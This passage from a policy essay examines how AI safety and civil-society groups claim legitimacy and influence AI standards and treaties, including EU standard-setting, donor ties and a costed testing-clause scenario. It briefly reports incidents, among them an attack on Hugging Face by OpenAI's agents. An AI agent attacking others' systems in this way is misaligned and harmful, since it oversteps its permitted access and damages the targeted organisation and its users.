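Most of what happened after July probably had more to do with the incidents than with the groups' advocacy. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The groups' letter refers to these requests, so it cannot have prompted them. The heads of leading laboratories had also called for slower development in September, which made it harder to dismiss the subject as a concern only of campaigners. Politicians who wanted an agreement could now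 cite an actual attack and the companies' own statements.

The groups' earlier work may still have affected how the EU responded. The Commission could question the companies under rules that FLI had started asking for in 2021, and it could call a meeting of experts who already knew the subject. No comparable rules or institutions existed internationally, and by late November the same incidents had led only to plans for talks at that level.

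## What gives unelected groups a claim to be heard?

Safety researchers helped write the EU's Code of Practice, and an organisation of small firms chairs a JTC 21 working group. Voters did not choose them and cannot remove them. The same is true of the Microsoft employees who lead national delegations, and of most people who have written technical standards. *Civil Society, Expert Communities, and Private Standards* reports that associations of electrical engineers founded the IEC in 1906 without governments, and that about two-thirds of the international NGOs that existed by 1988 were technical, economic or scientific bodies. Standards committees already accept that unelected people may take part, so a public-interest group only has to explain why it should be included.

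The same chapter distinguishes input legitimacy, which depends on who makes a rule and how, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether the rule works. It hypothesizes that, in general, a small circle of specialists will agree more easily than a broad range of participants but may ignore other views. Public-interest groups usually base their claim to be heard on expertise, representation of the people affected, independence from commercial interests, or fair procedure.

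### What a group has to show

A group that claims **expertise** must know something the committee doesn't, and others must be able to check it, for example by repeating a published test. The usual objection is that technical knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to decide questions of value. An engineer can estimate how often a recruitment tool rejects qualified applicants, but she has no special authority to decide how many wrong rejections are acceptable.

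The two questions are hard to keep apart when the science is uncertain. The sociologist Boström (2003), in *Environmental Organisations in New Forms of Political Participation*, notes that scientists are often reluctant to recommend a specific limit because any exact figure may be scientifically arbitrary. Swedish environmental groups were willing to recommend one. Their forestry standard combined arguments scientists had made with methods some foresters already used. AI safety groups do similar work when they turn research on loss of control into a testing requirement. Somebody has to do this work, but the weaker the evidence, the more the requirement depends on the group's own judgement.

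**Representation** requires a link to the people affected, who should be able to choose, instruct or replace whoever speaks for them. ETUC can point to its member unions, and the disability organisations chose their own 12 delegates to the UN working group. Most AI groups have no such link. People rarely know when recruitment software has rejected them, so few of them join an organisation that could speak for them. Groups that worry about human extinction have a harder problem, since they speak for everyone, including people not yet born. They can cite polls that show concern about AI, but those polls don't authorise any particular group to draft the rules.

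A group shows its **independence** by publishing its donors, its contracts and its staff's financial interests. Critics can reply that no group is free of interests, since a charity that campaigns on a danger also raises money from people who fear it. Independence mainly gives others a reason to believe that a group's technical advice is sincere, and doesn't make the group competent.

Under the argument from **fair procedure**, a group can have a claim to be heard even if it is wrong. CEPS's *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023) made this argument when JTC 21's work was still at an early stage. Companies had more votes and money than other participants, although the standards would help define when an AI system respects fundamental rights. The think tank therefore wanted "new forms of democratic accountability", such as more effective participation by civil society.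 A group that relies on this argument should be as open about its own members and positions as it asks the committee to be. However, equal rights to attend mostly help those who can afford to attend. Participation can also make a decision look fair when others have already made it, which is why some groups distrusted the consultation on the Code.

A group may have a strong claim to be heard on one ground and a weak claim on another. The Code's drafters had expertise and no financial stake in the outcome, but the people affected had not chosen them. ETUC's claim to represent workers is much stronger than its claim to technical expertise in neural networks.

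### How groups gain authority

*Transnational Multi-Stakeholder Standardization* (Tamm Hallström and Boström, 2010) compares ISO 26000, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and a similar council for fisheries. *The challenges in achieving the “social” dimension of sustainable development* (Boström, 2010) examines the FSC more closely, drawing on 29 interviews and a colleague's observations at its 2008 general assembly in Cape Town. Boström divides the resources that give members power into four kinds: material (money and staff), symbolic (a trusted name), cognitive (knowledge and the ability to present it) and social (allies and contacts).

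The FSC's social chamber has as many votes as each of the other two, but it was short of all four resources, and many of its members found it hard to use their votes effectively. WWF and Greenpeace could employ people to follow forest standards every day, while representatives of indigenous groups often could not pay for the flight to a meeting. Some did not speak English or Spanish well enough to follow the discussion.

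Trade unions were the strongest members of the social chamber, and its interviewees also considered the rules on working conditions stronger than those on indigenous peoples and local communities. Boström plausibly links effective participation to better rules, but the rules on working conditions were probably also easier to write, because the drafters could refer to existing international labour conventions. They had no equally simple way to decide what counts as a local community.

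A group's reputation helps it more on some topics than on others. Environmental organisations had the best reputation in the FSC but found it harder to gain recognition in ISO 26000, whose main theme was social responsibility. Similarly, a group known for its research on loss of control may get little deference when a committee discusses discrimination in hiring.

Reputation can also help a very small organisation. Friends of the Earth Sweden had about 2,000 members, compared with 150,000 each for the country's two largest environmental groups. It lacked the staff to pursue its own agenda within the Swan, the Nordic countries' official eco-label. However, Boström points out that the label needed at least one environmental organisation to remain credible, so the group had some power because it could leave. ANEC and ETUC may have a little of this power in JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC must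 report to the Commission every six months on how they have enabled such groups to participate. Threatening to leave works less well for a group the committee could easily replace.

### How they lose it

Outside funding for a group's participation can weaken its claim to represent others. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has helped members from poorer countries travel to its assemblies, and the Swedish development agency and an environmental group paid for one such member to join a review of the rules on plantations. Without this money, these members would have had no voice. But one FSC staff member worried about creating "elites" who could get funding for international meetings while losing touch with the people they represented.

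The Annex III organisations face a related problem because they depend on EU grants, which the European Commission says grew between 2015 and 2023 as their workload increased. Public money protects them from pressure by companies, but they may have to criticise the institution that funds them, for instance when the Commission accepts a standard they consider too weak.

Authority can also fade as a group gets used to the body's routines. In Swedish eco-labelling, environmental groups could no longer attack their partner companies as freely, and the other participants expected them to use the internal complaints procedure before going to the press. The FSC's procedures became more complicated as it added working groups, consultations and regional bodies. An indigenous representative at her first general assembly described "a clique of an elite" who knew every guideline and argued about wording.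 A group needs experts with that knowledge to change a clause, but its members may no longer recognise their own concerns in what those experts discuss.

Groups can limit this risk by dividing the work. Greenpeace could criticise eco-labels from outside while other organisations helped to write them, much as Corporate Europe Observatory criticises JTC 21 while ETUC works inside it. The Swedish Society for Nature Conservation instead ran its own label, so it could decide how far to compromise through its internal democratic procedures.

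Groups that look like natural allies may have opposing interests. A trade unionist told Boström's team about companies that gave a village fresh water, a school or a mosque while paying their workers less than the minimum wage. When a union complained, villagers defended the company because they feared it would close. Both groups sat in the FSC's social chamber, along with academics, small landowners and indigenous organisations. One indigenous representative said, "it sometimes feels like we are our own chamber". The disagreement between villagers and unions was enough to weaken the chamber, without the company having to persuade either group.

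### Who pays for AI safety work?

Much of the money for AI safety has come from a few people. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has funded the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research, FAR.AI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Another major donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

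These donors also have ties to the AI labs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among Anthropic's first investors.

In October 2023 Politico reported that a fellowship programme with Open Philanthropy funding had placed staff in American congressional offices and government agencies working on AI. Critics quoted in the article feared this network would distract politicians from existing harms. They also thought some rules it favoured, such as licences for advanced models, would help the leading companies by keeping out smaller competitors.

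The groups' replies mostly concern their own finances. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models and free computing credits. Tallinn has described his investments as partly a way to gain a say on safety. In 2025, during a legal dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it and asked about their links to him. One of them, the youth-led group Encode, replied that Musk neither funded nor directed it.

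Many safety groups ask for policies that seem to conflict with the interests of the laboratories they are accused of serving. They supported outside testing in the Code of Practice when companies resisted it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to stop the development of more powerful models, which would destroy much of the value of an investment in Anthropic. Some rules that these groups support could still favour large companies without anyone intending it.

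Dependence on a few donors is harder to dismiss. Donors can have a large effect on a group's work by choosing which questions to fund, even if they don't dictate its conclusions. If five organisations with the same main donor make the same recommendation, a committee should not treat it as five independent opinions. JTC 21's experts had the same complaint about people from seven countries who turned out to share a manager. Testers who rely on free access from a company are also dependent, since the company can withdraw it if they publish something embarrassing.

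Other advocacy groups share this problem with safety groups. A few foundations pay for much of the work on AI and human rights in Europe, partly through a common fund. The Center for Democracy and Technology, whose European office now co-chairs the AI Act's Advisory Forum, accepts money from large technology companies. Safety groups differ in that some of their main donors have also owned shares in a company the rules are meant to control.

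### Present harms and future catastrophes

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Within days, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors responded that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and ignored existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of biased or false content. They wanted regulators to focus on the companies responsible for those harms instead of on imagined future AI.

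Part of this disagreement is about evidence. Human rights groups can often point to identifiable victims, while safety groups argue that if the danger is a catastrophe, waiting for victims means acting too late. The two sides also disagree about responsibility. Critics of the safety groups think that talk of uncontrollable machines makes the results of a company's choices look unavoidable. The safety groups could answer that they want to restrict those choices.

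A third disagreement, over whether concern about catastrophic risk crowds out concern about immediate harms, is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but weaker evidence about how a drafting group with little time and a short list of priorities would behave. The Code's drafters kept loss of control but not discrimination on their mandatory list, though that does not prove that one displaced the other.

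The two sides have sometimes worked together. In November 2017 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held an event at the UN talks in Geneva to show *Slaughterbots*, a short film that FLI had made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down individual people. Human Rights Watch worried mainly about civilians and the laws of war, while FLI was also concerned that such drones could become cheap weapons of mass destruction. Both wanted a treaty, so they did not have to agree on which danger was greater. FLI could also work with a campaign that was already established.

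Cooperation went further in California, where three organisations sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the most advanced models. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which is concerned mainly with catastrophe. Another, Economic Security California Action, campaigns against concentrated economic power. The third was Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 to oppose a ballot measure on the use of risk-scoring algorithms in bail decisions. The governor vetoed the bill after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Encode and Economic Security California Action then joined another safety group in sponsoring a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law in September 2025.

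Both bills contained something for each side. They required safety measures for the largest developers, protected employees who report dangers, and included plans for a public computing cluster that would make researchers less dependent on large companies. Encode was also well placed to bring the groups together because it had started with a civil-rights campaign and later taken up catastrophic risk. Boström calls this kind of work "frame bridging", or connecting a proposal to what other people already know and want.

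Groups with similar aims did not always cooperate. In April 2023, Gebru and researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI from the AI Act. FLI had been asking for much the same thing since 2021. But the argument over the pause letter had begun only two weeks earlier, and the two camps made their case separately.

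### Should the industry help to write the rules?

Under Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's (WHO) tobacco control convention, adopted in 2003, governments must protect their tobacco policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 call the conflict between the industry and public health "fundamental and irreconcilable". They advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and to keep the companies' employees off committees that set health policy. Companies must still supply information about their products. The convention also encourages NGOs to take part, but only those with no ties to the industry.

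The European Commission told the Ombudsman that conflict-of-interest rules would deprive JTC 21, which drafts AI standards, of AI providers' expertise. It added that companies will be the main users of the standards, so their active participation is reasonable.

The reason for the tobacco rule applies only partly to AI. Governments want people to stop smoking, and a cigarette company can't share that aim and stay in the cigarette business. With AI, most governments want companies to sell safe systems, and many companies would like clear rules for doing so. But on some questions the conflict is nearly as sharp as with tobacco. A developer can explain how to test a model, but it has a direct financial interest in whether a bad result delays the model's release. This suggests restricting companies' role in particular decisions rather than excluding them from the whole process.

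The Commission's reason, expertise, also has limits, because cigarette makers had plenty of it. Stella Bialous and Derek Yach showed in 2001 that the industry had largely determined ISO's methods for measuring the tar and nicotine in smoke. The ISO test used a machine that left the ventilation holes in a cigarette's filter open. Smokers often cover these holes with their lips or fingers and inhale more, so "light" cigarettes looked less harmful than they were. Any competent laboratory could reproduce the test, but the results misrepresented what smokers inhaled. The Commission's checklist for AI standards asks for tests that are both reproducible and appropriate. The tobacco case suggests that ensuring a test is appropriate requires people with no stake in the result.

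The Commission has shown that it can get expertise in other ways. It considers its own officials qualified to assess the AI standards, and it had independent experts write the Code of Practice while companies supplied information and comments. Still, its argument is stronger for JTC 21 than these examples imply. Writing a standard takes more work than reviewing one, and JTC 21's standards must suit many kinds of products, while the Code's safety chapter applies to only a few developers.

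A strict rule would also affect advocacy groups. In 2017 Yach, who had been one of the leading officials behind the tobacco convention, started the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The cigarette company Philip Morris International had promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. The foundation said its statutes guaranteed its independence, but the WHO told governments not to work with it. Many of Yach's former allies no longer trusted his organisation, although few people knew more about tobacco policy than he did.

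An equally strict rule for AI would exclude any organisation that developers pay to test their models. METR might qualify, depending on whether free computing credits count as support. Groups whose donors have invested in Anthropic would be harder to judge. The EU's Scientific Panel has a narrower rule, which excludes people only for their own jobs or contracts with developers.

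## Which of these methods can AI safety groups use?

The landmine campaign left a forum where talks were blocked, the island states borrowed lawyers, and 5Rights brought its own text. Each method relied on conditions that may not hold for advanced AI, so a safety group with a good claim to be heard could still pick one that won't work. The right method also depends on what the group wants, because limiting how powerful AI models may become is a very different demand from requiring companies to test what they sell in Europe.

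### Which conditions does advanced AI meet?

Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a treaty limiting the training of powerful models would achieve little without those two governments. The EU, however, can regulate sales in its own market without their consent. Its AI Act applies to American companies that offer models there, so a European standard can affect developers whose governments would never sign a treaty. But a company can keep a model out of Europe or use it only in its own laboratory, where people could still lose control of it.

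**Victims.** Safety groups can now point to real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but they have no equivalent of the survivors who spoke at landmine conferences, because the catastrophes they fear most have not happened. Governments banned blinding lasers without waiting for victims, but few of them had much to lose from the ban.

An authority can check a company's test by asking for the test plan and results and repeating the test. Establishing that the company chose the right test is harder, as the ISO method for "light" cigarettes showed. A limit on training is even harder to check, because inspectors would need to know what is happening in data centres that may be secret.

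Suppose an outside test costs €200,000 and takes four weeks, and the product would earn €5 million a week. If the company has to wait for the result, the delay costs it €20 million, a hundred times the fee. The company will probably care more about the timing than the fee. A safety group could offer to let testing start during development, as long as the company can't release the product before the results are in.

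Developers release new models every few months, while a standard or treaty takes years. A clause that names a particular test will go out of date sooner than one that specifies who must test a system and when.

### Are arms control and environmental treaties good models?

AI is often compared to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from them. These works also list important differences. AI is hard to monitor because it is software, and it changes quickly. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI also lacks a shared view of its danger like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

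*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) nevertheless considers the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the chemical weapons regime the strongest precedents for enforceable rules on AI, because both combine legal duties with independent inspections. The comparison is most plausible for the chips used to train models. Baker, in one of the studies Hatz reviews, thinks verification could be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips come from few suppliers. But they warn that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that controls on chips may no longer stop a trained model from spreading once someone releases it.

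The political objection is more serious. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If they are right, an AI treaty that locks in one country's advantage will look unfair to that country's rivals, however well a campaign drafts it.

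*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on the nuclear comparison, partly because AI researchers already understand ideas such as deterrence. That is a good reason to use the comparison in a paper for researchers, but their familiarity with it won't persuade diplomats to accept an inspection clause. The paper itself argues that traditional arms control is not prepared for the risks of military AI.

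Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives people concepts for discussing rivalry between states, helps them avoid approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a convincing reason to study nuclear history, but a coalition writing a clause also needs the mechanism it copies to work for AI.

It may be safer to copy one mechanism than a whole treaty. Michael Wilford, for example, took parts of the islands' insurance clause from rules on nuclear accidents and oil spills. Some works in Hatz's review suggest adapting incident reporting from aviation and nuclear power, or the rule that operators must show in advance that their risks are below a set limit. A group can propose either without claiming that AI is like a bomb.

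Environmental treaties offer other mechanisms. Several of the proposals Hatz reviews would borrow functions from the UN's climate science panel. For binding rules, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a more useful model than the climate convention. Its members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Members can also vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without ratifying it again.

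Both features would help with AI, where important states may stay out of a treaty and its text may quickly become outdated. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for many of the products they gave up, while an AI developer may have nothing as profitable to replace its most capable model. Trade restrictions would also be harder to enforce, because people can send a model across a border as a file.

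### What each method needs

| Method | Condition it needs | Does advanced AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forum change | The rule is useful without the states that refuse it | Yes for rules on selling in members' markets. No for limits on training, unless the United States and China join |
| Supplying text | A usable draft and someone entitled to submit it | Yes in standards work. Treaty drafts exist but have no government behind them |
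| Secondment | Talks on the subject, and a delegation that needs help and shares the group's aim | Partly. Many governments probably lack specialists, but nobody is negotiating a treaty on advanced AI |
| Holding an editor's post | An active project, a nomination and staff for several years | Yes for high-risk systems. Not yet for general-purpose models in JTC 21 |
| Founding a rival body | Buyers or authorities that insist on its standard | Not clearly. Developers could also set up an easier scheme |

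Supplying text and holding an editor's post are the most realistic methods for now. However, the EU's standards work does not yet cover the models that safety groups worry about most. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and had instead pointed developers to the Code of Practice. Only a harmonised standard, however, gives developers a presumption of conformity. A group that learns the procedure by working on standards for high-risk systems would be better prepared when the Commission makes that request.

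### A testing requirement, from Dublin to publication

A five-person safety group in Dublin might want to add a clause to the European standard on AI risk management. The clause would require outside testers to test a high-risk system before its release and after every major update, and the provider to keep the results.

The clause sets no pass mark because the group would probably not get one. Pouget and colleagues doubt that JTC 21's experts can set numerical limits for products as varied as AI systems, the way food scientists can for lead. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) adds that the Commission's research centre wants a small number of requirements that apply across systems and sectors. A rule about who does the testing fits that preference better than a list of tests for one kind of model.

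Suppose the first version of the standard goes out for enquiry in early 2027, under the faster procedure for late AI standards. The group has missed its chance to change that version. CEN and CENELEC (2025) explained that if such a draft passes the enquiry and skips the final vote, JTC 21 will deal with the comments only in the next version. They also assigned the late drafts to groups of selected experts. Several key participants opposed that decision, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). A newcomer would probably not be among those experts, so the group aims for the second version. The dates and hours below are assumptions.

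| Stage | Dates | The group's work | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish mirror committee | January–June 2027 | Joins, comments on the first version, gets its expert nominated | 300 |
| Drafting of the second version | July 2027–June 2028 | Supplies the clause and defends it in meetings | 900 |
| Enquiry | July–September 2028 | Looks for support in other countries' committees | 250 |
| Comment resolution | October 2028–April 2029 | Negotiates over objections | 600 |
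| Final vote | May 2029 | Answers questions from national committees | 50 |
| Publication | June 2029 | Sends the Commission its view of the text | 100 |

The work totals 2,200 hours over two and a half years, or 10% of the group's time if each employee works 1,760 hours a year. At €50 an hour, that time costs €110,000, and five trips at €1,200 each bring the total to €116,000. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC called this kind of work a full-time job. If she is right, the group needs 4,400 hours, or 20% of its time.

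**The fee** for joining a technical committee hardly matters. According to the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), the Irish, Austrian and Cypriot standards bodies let everyone join for free, and the French and Danish bodies waive the fee for societal groups and academics. Elsewhere, even a fee of €1,000 a year would be only about 2% of the group's costs.

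**The mirror committee** could be difficult, since many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. But at this stage the group only needs the committee to nominate its expert, not to support its clause. A code of conduct requires experts to work for "the net benefit of the European community", so she has to defend the clause on that basis and not as her employer's policy.

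An expert from a safety group may also have to overcome some prejudice about her technical knowledge. In the same peer review, 70% of the national standards bodies thought a lack of technical knowledge kept underrepresented groups out, but only 9% of stakeholders named it as an obstacle. Societal groups said their experts often felt isolated in technical discussions. A safety group with engineers on its staff could try the proposed procedure on a real product and bring the results to the meeting.

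**The working group** has fewer active drafters than its size suggests. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts over 1,000 contributing experts, but that includes people in the national bodies, and only a minority write text. CEN and CENELEC told the Council of the EU that many of the experts were new to standards drafting. Someone who brings a complete clause in the right format is therefore useful even at her first meeting.

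She still needs allies. One might be the AI task force at ANEC, the consumer organisation. It has nine experts and money from the European AI & Society Fund, according to *Ongoing and past projects*. Small firms object that they can't afford outside testers. The group agrees that a company with fewer than 50 employees may have its own staff do the testing, if those staff did not develop the system. It refuses to add "where appropriate" to the clause, because any company could then decide that testing was inappropriate.

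**The enquiry** decides whether the clause stays in the draft. Suppose the German, French and Dutch committees all want to delete it. Their countries have about 37% of the population counted in these votes, enough to block the draft. The group asks a German consumer organisation to argue for the clause in DIN, the German standards body. DIN's *How to participate* says that all stakeholders can take part in DIN's AI work. If Germany changes sides, France and the Netherlands have only about 19% and can't block the draft on their own.

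Germany agrees on condition that large companies may also use their own staff who are independent of the development team. The group accepts, although it wanted outsiders. Because this is a technical change, the standard needs a final vote, which CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* shortens to four weeks. A committee that wants to avoid the extra vote will be reluctant to add anything new at this point, so the clause had to be in the draft before the enquiry.

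The group could still fail at any stage. Suppose it has a 50% chance of getting the clause into the draft, a 50% chance of keeping it there, and an 80% chance that CEN and CENELEC publish the standard and the Commission cites it. Its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%, so one success costs €580,000 on average. If support in a few large countries raises the chance of keeping the clause to 75%, the overall chance rises to 30% and the average cost falls to about €387,000. These odds are invented, but they suggest that the group should start looking for foreign allies well before the enquiry.

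### The same demand in a treaty

Now suppose the group wants a treaty under which governments must require independent testing of the most capable models before release. It spends two years finding a sponsor and helping it obtain a mandate, then two more years following the negotiations. With two people working full-time and 12 trips at €2,500 each, this costs about €734,000 and takes 40% of the group's time. These figures don't include work on ratification.

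If the talks work by consensus, the United States or China can weaken the testing duty to a promise to "encourage" testing. Under a two-thirds rule, supporters can adopt the full duty, but the two governments that matter most may not join. A clause that covers only models developed in member states would then miss most of the leading companies.

The group could rewrite the clause so that members must keep untested models off their markets. This would cover foreign companies, as the AI Act does, and would give companies in non-member states a reason to want their governments to join. But the United States would probably attack it as a trade barrier, and members would struggle to stop people from downloading freely released models.

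Members would also want proof that other countries' tests were genuine. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, because each side may reveal sensitive information. Governments might therefore agree to share their testing methods but not detailed results.

A full treaty campaign is too much for five people, but they could write the testing article in 300 hours, at a cost of €15,000. They could then offer it, and perhaps a lawyer's help, to any government that becomes interested. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered radical plans for nuclear control that would normally have seemed naive. Most of those plans failed, but a group that waits for a similar crisis before it starts drafting will probably be too late.

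The European standard is the better choice for this group now because it is cheaper, the procedure already exists, and American companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe would have a reason to follow it. The treaty would be more valuable if it succeeded, since it could cover the most capable models and more countries.

### What could go wrong if the group succeeds?

**The standard could be too weak.** The Dublin group asked for outside testers and got employees from another team. Those employees answer to the same chief executive as the developers, so a company could test poorly and still have a presumption of conformity. That could leave the public worse off than having no standard. Companies could also cite the safety group's participation as evidence that the rule was strict.

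The best reply is that the committee would probably have written a standard anyway, and that it would have been weaker without the group. The European Commission can also refuse to cite a standard or withdraw its citation, but it says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the required procedure and meets the law's requirements. It can therefore reject a standard that falls short of the law, but it can't ask for outside testers merely because they would be safer. The group should decide before the negotiations which concessions would make it oppose the whole text.

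**The text could be out of date.** In the example, engineers would first use the clause in 2029, two years after the group wrote it. An outdated test could be worse than none if it convinced people that a dangerous system was safe. A group that fears this might prefer to wait until researchers know more about testing.

But companies need standards now, and whatever the committee writes in the meantime will become the draft that everyone else amends. The group can reduce the risk by putting the lasting duties in the main text and the test methods in a separate document that the committee can revise sooner. The standard could also require providers to review their methods whenever a system gains an important new ability. JTC 21 plans to start on the next version of its accelerated standards immediately after publication, so the first text need not last long. However, any revision also gives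 opponents a chance to remove the clause.

**Work on standards could take time away from work on legislation.** While the group's expert argues about test records, legislators may be deciding which systems the law covers. A standard can't extend the law to a model that legislators left out. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) concluded that standards were also unlikely to settle the difficult political questions in the AI Act's requirements. Most of the experts in that study thought the barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time required, were prohibitive. A small group might achieve more by spending the same 2,200 hours lobbying members of parliament.

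A law can lose much of its effect if nobody outside industry helps write the standards. Missing standards can also delay a law. According to the European Parliament, late standards were one reason legislators postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. So helping to finish a standard can protect legislation, while a long fight over one clause can give opponents an excuse for another postponement.

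The Dublin group can limit the time it risks by deciding in advance when to stop. If its clause is not in the draft by June 2028, after 1,200 hours of work, the group could file one comment during the enquiry and give the remaining 1,000 hours to legislation.
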